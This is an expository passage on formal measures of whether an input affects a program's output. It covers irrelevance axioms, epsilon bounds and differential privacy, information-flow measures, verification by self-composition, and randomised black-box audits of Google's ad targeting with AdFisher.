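The intersection rule can fail for independence when variables are copies of one another. Suppose X, Y and W all record the same coin flip. X gives no further information about Y once we know W, or about W once we know Y, but knowing X alone tells us the values of both. Interventions avoid this problem because we can set copies to different values. If Y and W copy X, changing X still changes Y when W is held fixed, so the first premise of right intersection is false.

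### Which models have a complete set of axioms

A set of rules is sound if every statement it proves is true, and complete if it proves every statement that follows from the premises. Bonet's system has nine axioms. One covers ordinary logic, five are the rules listed earlier, and three are new. One of the new ones, weak transitivity, allows us to infer X ↛ Y | ZW from X ↛ YW | Z and W ↛ Y | ZX. Bonet proved that the nine are sound for every model that has exactly one solution after each intervention, including models with loops. Completeness is harder to obtain:

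| Class of models | Known complete set of rules for irrelevance |
|---|---|
| A single graph without loops covers all background states | the nine axioms and one additional rule |
| No loop in any one background state, but arrows may reverse between states | the nine axioms and a different additional rule |
| Exactly one solution after every intervention | none |

The lender's model belongs to the first class. In an example of the second, X1 copies X2 in one background state and X2 copies X1 in another. Neither state's graph has a loop, but the combined graph does.

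The additional rules are less like ordinary axioms. The rule for the first class lets us infer a statement if it holds in every way of completing our premises that satisfies the nine axioms and produces a graph without loops. For example, if X affects Y, we can infer that Y does not affect X. A computer can apply the rule, because a finite set of variables has finitely many statements to check. Bonet left open which simpler axioms could replace the rule for the second class.

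Bonet also did not know whether the nine axioms alone are complete for the third class, and the question appears to still be open. The results for the first two classes can't settle it, because Bonet gives a model with a loop that satisfies a combination of irrelevance statements that no model in either of those classes can satisfy.

Complete axioms exist for richer languages. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, Joseph Halpern gave them for statements about particular values, such as "if the group entry were 1, the lender would refuse", in models with exactly one solution after each intervention. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) reports that models without loops need one more axiom, and that a complete set also exists for all causal models, including those with no solution or several. *Strongly complete axiomatization for a logic with probabilistic interventionist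 counterfactuals* (2023) gives complete axioms for a language that combines interventions with probabilities. These results don't show that Bonet's nine axioms are enough, because proofs in the richer languages can use statements about particular values, which his language can't express.

Milan Studený proved in 1992 that no finite set of axioms is complete for conditional independence. *Causal models have no complete axiomatic characterization* (2008) concerns the independence statements associated with causal graphs, not statements about the effects of interventions, so it does not contradict Bonet, despite its title.

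## When the effect is small but not zero

Causal irrelevance is all or nothing. If changing the group field raises the chance of approval from 37.5% to 37.6%, the field is relevant, just as it would be if the change raised the chance to 100%. For many programs, this yes-or-no test is too coarse. An agency that publishes the number of people with a disease can't make that number independent of everybody's answers, but it can limit how much any one answer affects it. Researchers measure such effects mainly by the ratio of output probabilities under different interventions or by the number of bits of information that pass from the input to the output.

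### Bounding a ratio

Datta and colleagues relax the definition of irrelevance by a factor. X has epsilon-irrelevance to O in the background B if, for all values x1 and x2 and every output o,

Pr[O=o | do(X=x1), B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[O=o | do(X=x2), B].

Since x1 and x2 can be swapped, the ratio of the two probabilities must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. If ε is 0, they must be equal, which is ordinary irrelevance. If ε is 0.1, an intervention can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely.

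In the lender's pool, the lower-cutoff rule approves 3/8 of applicants under do(X=0) and 5/8 under do(X=1). The chance of approval rises by a factor of 5/3, and the chance of refusal falls by the same factor, so the smallest ε that works is ln(5/3), or about 0.51. For the reversed rule, the smallest ε is 0 because its effects cancel in this pool.

The bound covers every output, so a rare output can determine ε. Suppose a program refers one application in a thousand to the fraud department when the group entry is 1, but one in a million when it is 0. Then ε is at least ln(1000), or 6.9, although the entry changes almost nobody's outcome. A program that approves 50% of applicants with one entry and 60% with the other has an ε of only 0.22. If an output is possible under one intervention and impossible under another, no finite ε satisfies the bound.

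If a form has several group codes, comparing one code with each of the others is enough to test for exact irrelevance. Bounding a small effect takes more care, because two codes that are each within a factor of e^ε of a third can differ from each other by a factor of up to e^(2ε).

Noninterference has a matching approximate form, which compares the probabilities with the other inputs fixed. A program s has epsilon-noninterference for X if, for all x1, x2, a and o,

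Pr[s(x1, a, R)=o] ≤ e^ε × Pr[s(x2, a, R)=o].

The only source of chance here is R, the program's own random numbers. A deterministic program gives each output with probability 0 or 1, so it either satisfies exact noninterference or fails for every finite ε, as the lower-cutoff and reversed rules do.

A softer version of the lower-cutoff rule does better. It still approves all high scores and refuses all low ones, but it approves a middle score with probability 1/2 when the entry is 0 and 3/4 when the entry is 1. The chance of refusal at a middle score is therefore 1/2 when the entry is 0 and 1/4 when it is 1. Changing the entry never changes the probability of an outcome by more than this factor of 2, so the rule has epsilon-noninterference with ε = ln 2, about 0.69.

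Datta and colleagues prove that epsilon-noninterference implies epsilon-irrelevance, with the same ε, in every background where R is fresh (independent of everything else). The proof has three steps:

1. Write the probability of output o under do(X=x1) as a sum over the other inputs: each value a contributes its share of the population times Pr[s(x1, a, R)=o]. Freshness matters here, because it ensures that R has the same distribution at every a.
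2. Replace x1 with x2 in every term. By epsilon-noninterference, each original term is at most e^ε times the new one.
3. Take the common factor e^ε outside the sum. The population shares are the same under both interventions, so what remains is the probability of o under do(X=x2).

Averaging can also make the ratio much smaller. In the lender's pool, the softer rule approves 1/2 of applicants under do(X=0) and 9/16 under do(X=1). The largest ratio is 8/7, for refusals, so ε is only 0.13. The effect is diluted by applicants with high and low scores, for whom the entry makes no difference. In a town where everybody has a middle score, ε is the full 0.69. Conversely, a program with epsilon-irrelevance in every background has epsilon-noninterference, because those backgrounds include ones in which everybody has the same score.

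### Differential privacy as the same bound on every row

Differential privacy applies this bound to databases. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith presented the definition in March 2006 as "ε-indistinguishable", and Dwork gave it its present name that July. Each row of the database holds one person's answer or a blank. A program is ε-differentially private if changing any single row, whatever the other rows contain, changes the probability of each output by a factor of at most e^ε. As Datta and colleagues point out, this is epsilon-noninterference for each row in turn, where X is that row and A is all the others.

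Setting ε to 0 would make the output useless, because its probabilities would be the same for every database. We can turn any database into any other by changing one row at a time, and none of these changes would affect the probabilities.

A survey of a genetic disease can achieve a positive ε by adding random noise to the number of positive answers. A common choice is Laplace noise, where an error of z has probability density proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Suppose the true count is 40 or 41, depending on one person's answer, and the survey publishes 45. The error is 5 or 4, and the two densities differ by a factor of e^ε. No published number could give a larger factor, because one answer moves the true count by at most 1. Changing k answers moves it by at most k, so the factor is at most e^(kε).

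Medical researchers measure effects with the ratio of two such probabilities, called the relative risk or risk ratio. Tschantz and colleagues therefore describe differential privacy as a limit on the size of an effect. They extend the limit to any two variables in a causal model and prove that the exponents of these limits add. If a person's row changes the probability of a first report by a factor of at most e^ε1, and that of a second report by at most e^ε2 whatever value we hold the first report at, then it changes the probability of the pair by at most e^(ε1+ε2). This is because the probability of the pair is the product of those two probabilities.

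The first report must be held fixed when finding ε2. In the earlier example of the digits on the letter and the envelope, the group entry has no effect on either digit alone. But once we hold the letter's digit fixed, the entry determines the envelope's digit, so no finite ε2 exists and the theorem does not apply. If the second report uses only the first report and fresh random numbers, ε2 is 0. People can therefore analyse a published count however they like without increasing the effect of anyone's row on the results.

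### Does differential privacy assume independent data?

Researchers have argued for years about whether differential privacy assumes that different people's data are independent, although its definition does not mention a population. Tschantz and colleagues trace the dispute to 2011, when Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that a privacy definition should require hiding all evidence that a person took part. They believed that one row could contain all this evidence only if the rows were independent. The next year, they wrote of proving that "differential privacy assumes independence between records". Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal made similar statements in 2016, and McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called three of their sentences false. Cuff and Yu instead said the definition assumes that the adversary already knows every row but one.

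Dwork had anticipated part of the objection in 2006. She wrote that a harmful disclosure about a participant could still occur, but that "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

According to Tschantz and colleagues, everyone in this dispute agrees on the mathematics. They disagree because "changing" a person's data can mean setting it or learning that it is different. The earlier example of Ada and her son Byron, whose status for the disease copies hers, shows how much this matters. Suppose both answer truthfully and the survey publishes a noisy count with ε = 0.1:

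| Change | Answers that change | Largest factor for any output |
|---|---|---|
| Set Ada's answer | Ada's | e^0.1, or 1.11 |
| Set Byron's status | Byron's | e^0.1, or 1.11 |
| Set Ada's status | Ada's and Byron's | e^0.2, or 1.22 |
| Learn that Ada's answer is different | Ada's and Byron's | e^0.2, or 1.22 |

Ada's status affects the count through both answers, so the bound doubles. According to an earlier version of the paper, the bound could grow to n times ε if her status affected everybody's. Learning Ada's answer also doubles the bound because it is evidence of Byron's answer, even though it has no effect on his. Differential privacy guarantees the original ε only for the answer itself, and that guarantee needs no assumption about how people are related.

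There is more than one way to total the effects on a family. The effect of Ada's status is up to 2ε and that of Byron's is up to ε, so the sum is up to 3ε. But setting both at once changes only two answers, so the joint effect is at most 2ε. Tschantz and colleagues prefer the sum when the variables belong to different people, since both people lose privacy. They prefer the joint effect when the variables describe one topic about one person, such as weight and waist size.

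They compare eight possible definitions, all of which require output probabilities to stay within a factor of e^ε when one row changes:

| How the comparison treats the rows | Populations it must hold for | Relation to differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program on two databases that differ in one row | none needed | the original definition |
| Condition on every row | all | equivalent |
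| Condition on the changed row only | all | stronger |
| Condition on the changed row only | all with independent rows | equivalent |
| Set every row | all | equivalent |
| Set every row | one given population | equivalent |
| Set the changed row only | one given population | weaker |
| Set the changed row only | all | equivalent |

The definitions that use conditioning consider only values with a probability above zero. The definitions that set every row overwrite the whole population, so using one population works as well as using all of them.

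When we set only one row, the others still come from the population, so the test can miss an effect. Tschantz and colleagues prove this with a database of two rows, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2, in a population where nobody has the value 2. Their program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that it always outputs 0 if both rows are 2. Setting one row to 2 never triggers the exception, because the other row is always 0 or 1. The program therefore passes the test for this population with ε = 0, but it is not differentially private for any finite ε. If one row is 2, changing the other from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of outputting 1 from one half to zero.

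Effects can also cancel when every value occurs, as with the one-time pad. If both rows are independent fair coin flips, a program that reports whether they differ also passes with ε = 0, although it is not differentially private.

Requiring the bound for all populations rules out both programs. As with noninterference, the contents of all the other rows are certain in some of these populations, so the condition becomes the original definition. Tschantz and colleagues favour this characterisation because it concerns one person's row and needs no assumption of independence.

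An adversary who knows every row but one corresponds to conditioning on those known rows. Researchers often call this adversary strong, but an adversary who knows more doesn't always learn more from the output. If Byron's answer is always the same as his mother Ada's, someone who already knows his answer has nothing left to learn about hers, while someone who knows only that they are mother and son can learn about hers from the effect of both answers on the output.

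The critics are right that a differentially private count can reveal more about Ada than ε suggests. But independence is an assumption of a further conclusion about what people can infer, not of differential privacy itself. The bound on the effect of Ada's answer is the relevant one for her decision about whether to take part, but what people can infer about families also matters when deciding whether the survey should publish a count at all.

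### From outputs to beliefs and back

An observer may care less about how the output's probabilities vary with X than about how much the output changes their beliefs about X. Datta and colleagues prove that the two are closely related. Both comparisons use conditioning:

- **Outputs:** Pr[O=o | X=x1] and Pr[O=o | X=x2] are within a factor of e^ε of one another.
- **Beliefs:** Pr[X=x | O=o], the belief after seeing the output, is within a factor of e^ε of the earlier belief, Pr[X=x].

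By Bayes' rule, seeing the output o multiplies the probability of x by Pr[O=o | X=x] / Pr[O=o]. The denominator is an average of the probabilities of o given each value of X. If all those probabilities are within a factor of e^ε of one another, each is also within that factor of their average. Seeing the output therefore changes the probability of any x by at most a factor of e^ε.

In the other direction, the exponent doubles. If beliefs change by a factor of at most e^ε, the probability of an output for each value of X is within a factor of e^ε of the average. But that probability may be above the average for one value and below it for another, so the two probabilities can differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε).

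Suppose a lender approves 20% of a group that makes up one third of its applicants and 5% of everyone else, so it approves 10% overall. Learning that the lender approved someone doubles the probability that they belong to the smaller group, from 1/3 to 2/3, and halves the probability that they don't. Learning the lender's decision therefore changes beliefs about group membership by a factor of at most 2, although the approval rates differ by a factor of 4. A regulator who limits one of these factors should not assume that the same limit applies to the other.

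These results carry over to differential privacy when the observer regards the rows as independent. Learning a row's value then changes the output's probabilities just as setting it would, so a differentially private output changes beliefs about any row by a factor of at most e^ε. This bound does not follow for related people such as Ada and Byron.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith found a guarantee about beliefs that does not need independence. They compare what an adversary would believe after seeing the output if Ada gave her real answer with what the same adversary would believe if she gave a false answer or none. Differential privacy keeps these beliefs close, though with a larger ε, whatever the adversary knew in advance. The adversary may still learn a lot about Ada from the count, but would have learned nearly as much if she had stayed out of the survey.

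### Measuring the effect in bits

The ratio bound describes the worst case. Researchers measure average effects in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin flip. Mutual information is the usual measure of how many bits one variable gives about another. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent, so it is a poor guide to whether a program uses an input. In the lender's pool, the decision gives 0.049 bits about the group under the group-blind rule and none under the lower-cutoff rule, even though only the lower-cutoff rule uses the group.

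Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, replaced the conditional probabilities with interventional ones. Their information flow from X to O is the sum, over every x and o, of

Pr[X=x] × Pr[O=o | do(X=x)] × log2( Pr[O=o | do(X=x)] / Q(o) ).

Q(o) is the average probability of o when we set X to each of its values, weighted by how often that value occurs in the population. Information flow is therefore the mutual information we would find if we assigned the group field at random, keeping each value as common as before.

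For the lower-cutoff rule, the average chance of approval is one half, and the flow is

3/8 × log2(3/4) + 5/8 × log2(5/4) = 0.046 bits.

The sum is the same for both entries, so it is also the average. After such a lottery, someone who saw only the decision could guess the entry correctly 5/8 of the time, compared with 1/2 by blind guessing. The flow is zero for the group-blind and reversed rules.

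Ay and Polani also define the flow with other variables fixed. For the lender, fixing the score prevents the opposite effects from cancelling. We set the score to each of its values in turn, calculate the flow from the group entry, and average the results, weighting each by how common its score is. Under the lower-cutoff rule, the decision completely reveals the entry at middle scores, so the flow is one bit there and zero at other scores. Middle scores make up 1/4 of applicants, so the average is 0.25 bits. Under the reversed rule, the decision reveals the entry at high and low scores, which 3/4 of applicants have, so the average is 0.75 bits.

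Records alone can't determine these flows. One of Ay and Polani's examples resembles a form on which a lender enters the applicant's group in two boxes, using the same answer for both, so the boxes always agree. One program copies the first box to its output. Another does the same when the boxes agree, but otherwise flips a coin. The two programs behave identically on real forms. But with the second box fixed, the flow from the first box is 1 bit for the first program and 0.31 bits for the other, because the other's output is then random half of the time. The corresponding conditional mutual information is zero for both programs, since the first box can already be inferred from the second.

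If X is irrelevant, the flow from X is zero. Ay and Polani state that the converse holds if every value of the fixed variables occurs, but it also requires every value of X to occur. For example, if a program treats 0 and 1 the same but 2 differently, the flow from X is zero in a population where nobody has the value 2.

The flow is also small when one value of X is rare. If only one applicant in a hundred belonged to group 1 and 1/4 of applicants still had middle scores, the flow under the lower-cutoff rule with the score fixed would fall from 0.25 to 0.02 bits. The rule would still treat each member of group 1 exactly as before, so a small flow is weak evidence of how a program treats a small minority.

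A bound on the ratio also limits the flow. No output's probability can exceed its average by a factor of more than e^ε, so the logarithm in the formula is at most ε/ln 2, and the flow is at most about 1.44ε bits. But a small flow does not guarantee a bound on the ratio. If a program prints a warning for one application in a million when the group entry is 1, and never when it is 0, the flow is about half a millionth of a bit, yet no finite ε bounds the ratio. Protecting every individual requires a bound on the ratio, because the flow is an average and can be small even when a rare output completely reveals the entry.

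### Cutting the connection

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, object to both versions of information flow as measures of how strongly one variable directly affects another. When no other variable is held fixed, the flow can be zero even for an input that determines the outcome in most cases, as with the reversed rule.

Janzing and colleagues object to fixing the other variables, using the example of a program that outputs X xor Z, where X is a copy of a fair coin flip Z. The output is always 0. Setting Z also fixes X, so the flow from X to the output is zero, even though the output stays at 0 only because the program receives X. If Z were instead a copy of X, setting Z would leave X random and the flow would be 1 bit, although the program and the records would be the same. They hold that the strength of a direct effect should depend only on how the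 output responds to its inputs and on how those inputs are distributed together, not on which input copies the other.

The objection is strongest when the question is about a program, because an auditor can feed it any combination of inputs. For a natural system in which Z determines X, it is less clear that zero is wrong. The lender's model avoids the problem because the group entry and the score don't affect each other.

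Janzing and colleagues propose to think of each arrow in a causal graph as a wire. To measure an arrow's strength, they cut the wire and feed the open end with random values that have the same overall frequencies as X but no connection with anything else. They then measure how far this changes the joint distribution of all the variables, using relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For the arrow from X to O, the result is the average, over the cases that actually occur, of

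log2( Pr[s(x, a)=o] / Q(o | a) ),

where Q(o | a) is the chance of output o at score a after the cut.

One example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or preference.

For the lender, it means shuffling the group entries just before the program reads them. Under the lower-cutoff rule, an applicant in group 1 with a middle score is certain of approval before the shuffle and has an even chance afterwards. This change contributes log2(2), or 1 bit. An applicant in group 0 with a middle score goes from certain refusal to an even chance of approval, which also contributes 1 bit. The 200 applicants with middle scores make up 1/4 of the pool, so the strength is 0.25 bits. Under the reversed rule, the 600 applicants with high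 or low scores contribute 1 bit each, so the strength is 0.75 bits.

Under this measure, the strengths of separate inputs can't simply be added. Suppose a program receives three copies of the group entry and follows the majority. Cutting any one of the three wires changes nothing, because the other two copies still agree, so each wire has zero strength. Cutting all three removes the effect of the group altogether. Janzing and colleagues describe this case using an error-correcting code. An auditor who finds zero strength for each field on a form therefore has not shown that the fields have no effect together. In the program that outputs X xor Z, each wire has a strength of 1 bit, but the two together also have a strength of only 1 bit.

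Ay (2021) returned to the problem in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* with a measure whose parts do add up: the flow from one input, plus the flow from the other given the first, always equals the total information that the two inputs give about the output. The measure puts values of an input in the same class if they give the same output whatever the other inputs are, then calculates mutual information using these classes in place of the values. The group-blind rule gives the same decision for both group entries, so they form a single class and the flow from group to decision is zero.

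The drawback is that the division depends on the order in which we count the inputs. Under the lower-cutoff rule, the total is 1 bit. If we count the group first, it gets 0 bits and the score gets 1. If we count the score first, it gets 0.75 and the group gets 0.25.

The following table gives the results for the lender's three rules:

| Measure of the group entry's effect | Group-blind | Lower-cutoff | Reversed |
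|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ε for irrelevance in the lender's pool | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Smallest ε for noninterference | 0 | none | none |
| Ay and Polani's flow, score not fixed | 0 bits | 0.046 bits | 0 bits |
| Ay and Polani's flow, score fixed | 0 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Janzing and colleagues' strength | 0 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Ay's 2021 flow, counting the score first | 0 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.69 bits |

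Ay's figure for the reversed rule is lower because the score already gives some information about the group, so the decision adds less. For example, two thirds of the applicants with high scores belong to group 0.

Work on information flow also covers processes that change over time. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) reviews a measure that James Massey defined in 1990. At each step, it counts how many bits of information the history of one series gives about the present value of another, beyond what the second series' own past gives. The review describes uses in neuroscience, genetics and control engineering, and a recent proposal to measure how strongly context influences the text a language model generates.

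Directed information depends only on the joint distribution of the two series, so it can miss an effect that an intervention would reveal. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Ay and Polani in which two series copy each other's latest value at every step. Each value therefore equals the value two steps earlier in the same series, so after the first two steps the other series adds nothing to the prediction. Directed information stops increasing, even though every new value is still copied from the other series.

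## Proving irrelevance from code and detecting effects by experiment

Someone who can read a program's code can sometimes prove that an input never affects the output. Most customers and many auditors can only use the program. They can find strong evidence that an input has an effect, but no amount of use will prove that it has none.

### Comparing two copies of a program

Most tools for checking code look for a single bad run, such as one that divides by zero. Noninterference is harder to check because showing a violation takes a pair of runs, as with Alice's advertisements.

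*Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) describes a way to turn a claim about two runs into a claim about one. The verifier copies the program, renames the copy's variables so that the two versions share nothing, and puts the copy after the original. For the lender, the combined program is

- O1 := s(X1, A1)
- O2 := s(X2, A2)

The verifier assumes that A1 = A2, assumes nothing about X1 and X2, and tries to prove that O1 = O2 at the end. This is a claim about one run of one longer program, so ordinary tools can work on it. The technique is called self-composition. According to *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013), Barthe and colleagues used it to verify noninterference, and later researchers extended it to properties that compare more than two runs.

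The proof is easy for the group-blind rule, because each output depends only on a score and the two scores are equal. No such proof exists for the lower-cutoff rule, because setting X1 to 0, X2 to 1 and both scores to middle gives a refusal and an approval.

Teuber and Beckert point out that we can treat a program's random numbers as one more unprotected input. Both copies then receive the same random numbers, so a successful proof establishes deterministic irrelevance, which is more than noninterference requires. The one-time pad would fail this check, even though an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the message from its output.

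Self-composition can in theory handle any program, but *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification* (2019) calls it impractical in its plain form. To see why, suppose a program uses two loops to add up the whole numbers from 1 to a public number n, and a secret number h determines where the first loop stops and the second starts. If n is 5 and h is 2, the first loop adds 1 and 2, and the second adds 3, 4 and 5. If h is 4, the first loop adds 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second adds only 5. The total is 15 either way. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) uses a similar program as a test case.

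If one copy runs after the other, the tool must find a formula for each copy's total, here n(n+1)/2, before it can compare them. Running the copies side by side is much easier. When the copy with h = 2 finishes its first loop, it starts its second while the other copy waits. Both then continue one number at a time, one in its second loop and the other still in its first. Their counters and totals agree after every step, so the tool doesn't need the formula.

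Methods of this kind exploit the similarity between the two copies. According to *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally* (2022), small differences between the programs may make these methods inapplicable. The paper's example of a guarantee about two runs applies only if both finish. A program with such a guarantee could still reveal a secret by running forever for some values of the secret and stopping for others.

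### Why type systems reject harmless programs

A type system for information flow checks a program's code line by line instead of comparing runs. It labels each variable secret or public and rejects any line that copies a secret value into a public variable. It also rejects any change to a public variable inside a branch or loop whose condition depends on a secret. Such a change can leak whether a secret number is odd, even if the program never copies the number.

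These rules are quick to check, and a program that passes has noninterference. But because they track where values could go rather than what the program computes, they also reject some harmless programs. The program with two loops, for example, fails because the secret h controls the first loop, which changes the public total. A lending program would also fail if it multiplied the group entry by zero and added the result to the score, or if it checked the group entry and then applied the same cutoff to both groups.

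Better rules can accept more of these programs, but no automatic method can classify every program correctly. A program that runs a calculation and then prints a secret leaks the secret only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine for every calculation whether it ends. A method that always gives an answer and never accepts a leaky program must therefore reject some harmless ones.

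### Tax, loans and car insurance

Teuber and Beckert tried existing information-flow tools on questions of fairness, treating a person's group as the secret input. The largest program they analyzed calculates the tax that German employers deduct from wages. The German government publishes it as about 1,500 lines of Java code. The program also calculates church tax, so it takes the employee's religion as an input. A programming error could let religion affect the wage tax too, particularly because the code reuses many intermediate variables.

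Testing every case was impossible because the program has 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any whole number. Teuber and Beckert instead ran Joana, an automatic tool for Java, on the versions for 2015 to 2023. It showed that religion does not affect the wage tax in any of them, which no sample of tax returns could establish.

They used another tool, KeY, to prove noninterference for a small loan program that uses only the credit score. KeY helps a person construct a proof and automates parts of it. To measure how badly a program fails, they used a third tool, counterSharp, and a metric they call fairness spread. This is the largest gap between any two groups' chances of approval at each value of the unprotected input, averaged over the population. For the lender's mix of scores, the spread is 0 for the group-blind rule, 1/4 for the lower-cutoff rule and 3/4 for the reversed rule.

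If the program is deterministic and all scores are equally common, the spread can be found by counting. One of their examples has ten age groups and scores from 1 to 10. The program approves everyone who scores at least 8, but approves people who score 6 or 7 only if they are under 60. Eight of the scores always lead to the same decision, and two can lead to either, so there are 12 possible pairs of score and decision. Dividing 12 by the 10 scores and subtracting 1 gives a spread of 0.2. The tool took less than three seconds.

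Their car-insurance example checks a program together with an assumed model of the world. In the model, aggressive drivers have more accidents, and both aggression and gender affect how powerful a car people buy. The insurer can't observe aggression. Teuber and Beckert compared a program that sets premiums by engine power alone with one that uses both engine power and gender:

| Inputs to the premium program | Drivers whose premium would change with their gender |
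|---|---|
| Engine power | 36% |
| Engine power and gender | none |

The program that never receives gender does worse because gender still affects its output through engine power. The other program uses gender to cancel that effect. The intervention here changes the driver's gender in the model, which also changes the car, whereas do(X=x) changes only an entry on a form. The result therefore depends on whether the assumed model is right, which was not an issue for the tax program.

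After Favier's counterexample, Teuber and Beckert published a correction. It withdraws only their claims about equal approval rates within categories, so it does not affect either case study or the results on noninterference and fairness spread. We can still prove that the loan program above uses age only at scores of 6 and 7, but we can't infer equal approval rates from that proof. Teuber and Beckert left the extension of these tools to machine-learning systems for future work.

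### What outsiders can't prove

An outside auditor can't read Google's code or reset its computers to an earlier state. The auditor can only send inputs and watch some of the outputs. Tschantz and colleagues proved in 2014 that in this position, no method of analysis can be always right if it ever gives a definite answer:

- If a method ever concludes that a system has interference, it will wrongly reach that conclusion about some other system.
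- If a method ever concludes that a system has noninterference, it will also be wrong about some other system, provided there are at least two possible protected inputs and two possible visible outputs.

The proof for interference uses a system that replays recorded outputs. Suppose an auditor submits four applications to a lender's website, with group entries 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the website returns approve, refuse, approve, refuse. A method that infers interference from these results would also infer it for a system that always outputs that sequence, whatever anyone types. That system ignores its inputs, so it has noninterference and the inference would be wrong.

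The proof for noninterference uses a system that behaves exactly like the one the auditor saw if the first application has a group entry of 1, but gives different outputs if that entry is 0. The auditor started with a 1 and can't go back to the beginning, so the auditor never sees those outputs.

The theorems hold even if the auditor sees every input and output, and even if the system uses no random numbers. But they do not apply to someone who has a copy of the program and can restart it. That person can restart a deterministic program with only the protected input changed, and if the outputs differ, the program has interference.

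The theorems also rule out only certainty. A system that replays a recording can match the auditor's inputs only by luck, and an auditor who chooses those inputs at random can calculate the probability of a match. Suppose the auditor submits eight applications and randomly picks four to mark as group 1. There are 70 ways to choose the four, so a replaying system has at most a 1 in 70 chance of approving exactly those applications.

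### Random assignment and the permutation test

Tschantz and colleagues turn this idea into an experimental method:

1. Choose the units to compare. Google as a whole is only one unit, and advertisements shown to the same browser are closely connected. They therefore use separate browsers, each with its own cookies, to stand in for separate people.
2. Assign the input to the units at random, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. As with any randomised input, a dependence between input and output then indicates an effect.
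3. Treat the groups alike in every other way. If one group visits websites about cars, the other waits, and both start collecting advertisements at the same time.
4. Choose a test statistic, a number that measures how far the groups' outputs differ. Pilot studies can help with this choice, but it should come before the main results.
5. Calculate how often random assignment alone would produce a value at least as large.

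The last step is the permutation test. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the group entry in a user's profile affects how many loan advertisements a website shows. The auditor opens eight browsers, enters group 1 in four of them chosen at random, and enters group 0 in the rest. Each browser then loads the same pages, with these results:

| Group entry | Loan advertisements in each browser | Average |
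|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 9, 8, 5 | 8.5 |
| 0 | 7, 4, 3, 2 | 4 |

The difference between the averages is 4.5. If the entry has no effect, the counts don't depend on which browsers the auditor picked, so all 70 ways of dividing these eight numbers into two labelled groups of four were equally likely. Only two give a difference of 4.5 or more. One is the division that occurred, and the other swaps the 5 and the 7, which raises the difference to 5.5. The result of the test, called the p-value, is therefore 2/70, or 0.029.

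In general, if y is the list of results in order of treatment and S is the test statistic,

p = (number of reorderings of y for which S is at least S(y)) / (number of all reorderings of y).

Researchers often call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the input has no effect, not the probability that the input has no effect.

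A small experiment can't produce a small p-value. With three browsers in each group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six browsers into the two groups, so p is never below 0.05. Tschantz and colleagues calculate that an earlier design with three browsers in all could not have given a p-value below 1/6.

Unlike many common tests, the permutation test allows the units to affect one another, which is an important advantage for studying websites. One experiment used a new browser in each of ten rounds. The five browsers that ran alone received 37 different advertisements in total, compared with 25 for the five that each ran alongside seven others. Three repeats showed the same pattern.

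### The advertising experiments of 2014

Tschantz and colleagues compared several test statistics using data from Google's advertisements. In each of 20 runs, they started ten browsers and randomly chose five to visit websites about cars. All ten then collected up to 50 text advertisements each from the website of the *Times of India*. The runs produced 9,832 advertisements in total.

Ten browsers can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/252, or about 0.004. When the statistic counted advertisements with words such as "bmw" or "car", p was below 0.05 in 18 of the 20 runs. A cruder statistic, which recorded only whether each browser had seen any such advertisement, gave no significant results in the same data.

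Tschantz and colleagues also tried the standard chi-squared test, treating each advertisement as an independent observation. The result was significant in all 20 runs. But when they repeated the experiment with neither group visiting the car websites, the result was still significant in 12 runs. Each of the permutation tests gave a significant result in one run, the number expected by chance at a threshold of 1 in 20.

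*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) describes AdFisher, a tool used for larger experiments. The computer used could run only ten browsers at a time, and advertisements change from hour to hour. AdFisher therefore ran browsers in blocks of ten, randomly assigned half of each block to each treatment, and reshuffled the treatment labels only within blocks when computing p-values. It also chose the test statistic automatically, by training a classifier on the advertisements from 900 browsers and using it to predict the treatment of 100 others. If the treatment had no effect, about half of these predictions should have been correct.

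In one series, AdFisher changed the gender on Google's Ad Settings page, where users could edit the profile that Google used to choose advertisements. Each experiment used 1,000 browsers:

| Month and news website | Other websites visited first | Correct guesses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, *Times of India* | job websites | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| May, *Times of India* | none | 48% | 0.77 |
| July, *Times of India* | job websites | 55% | 0.20 |
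| July, *Guardian* | job websites | 57% | 0.12 |
| July, *Times of India* | job websites and ten popular ones | 56% | 0.14 |

The first result remained significant after a correction for running five experiments. It came mostly from two advertisements for a career-coaching service that promoted jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to browsers set to male and 318 times to browsers set to female.

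In another experiment, half the browsers visited websites about substance abuse. They later saw 3,309 advertisements for one rehabilitation centre, while the other half saw none. This effect, unlike the one for gender, appeared in all three repeats. Google's settings page listed no interests for either group, so users could not have learned from it that their visits had affected their advertisements.

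### When an experiment finds no effect

The July experiments do not show that Google had stopped using gender, because the two advertisements for highly paid jobs had become rare. In the July repeat on the *Times of India*, Google showed them only 48 times, to 15 of the 1,000 browsers. All 15 were set to male, but they were too few to establish an effect.

More data can solve that problem, but a null result can have other causes. An experiment can use an insensitive statistic, like the one that detected nothing in 20 runs about cars. It can also miss an effect that appears only in certain circumstances. In May, for example, AdFisher found an effect of gender among browsers that had visited job websites, but not among those that had gone straight to the news. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently. Datta and colleagues mention that Google could have noticed that all of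 AdFisher's browsers shared one internet address.

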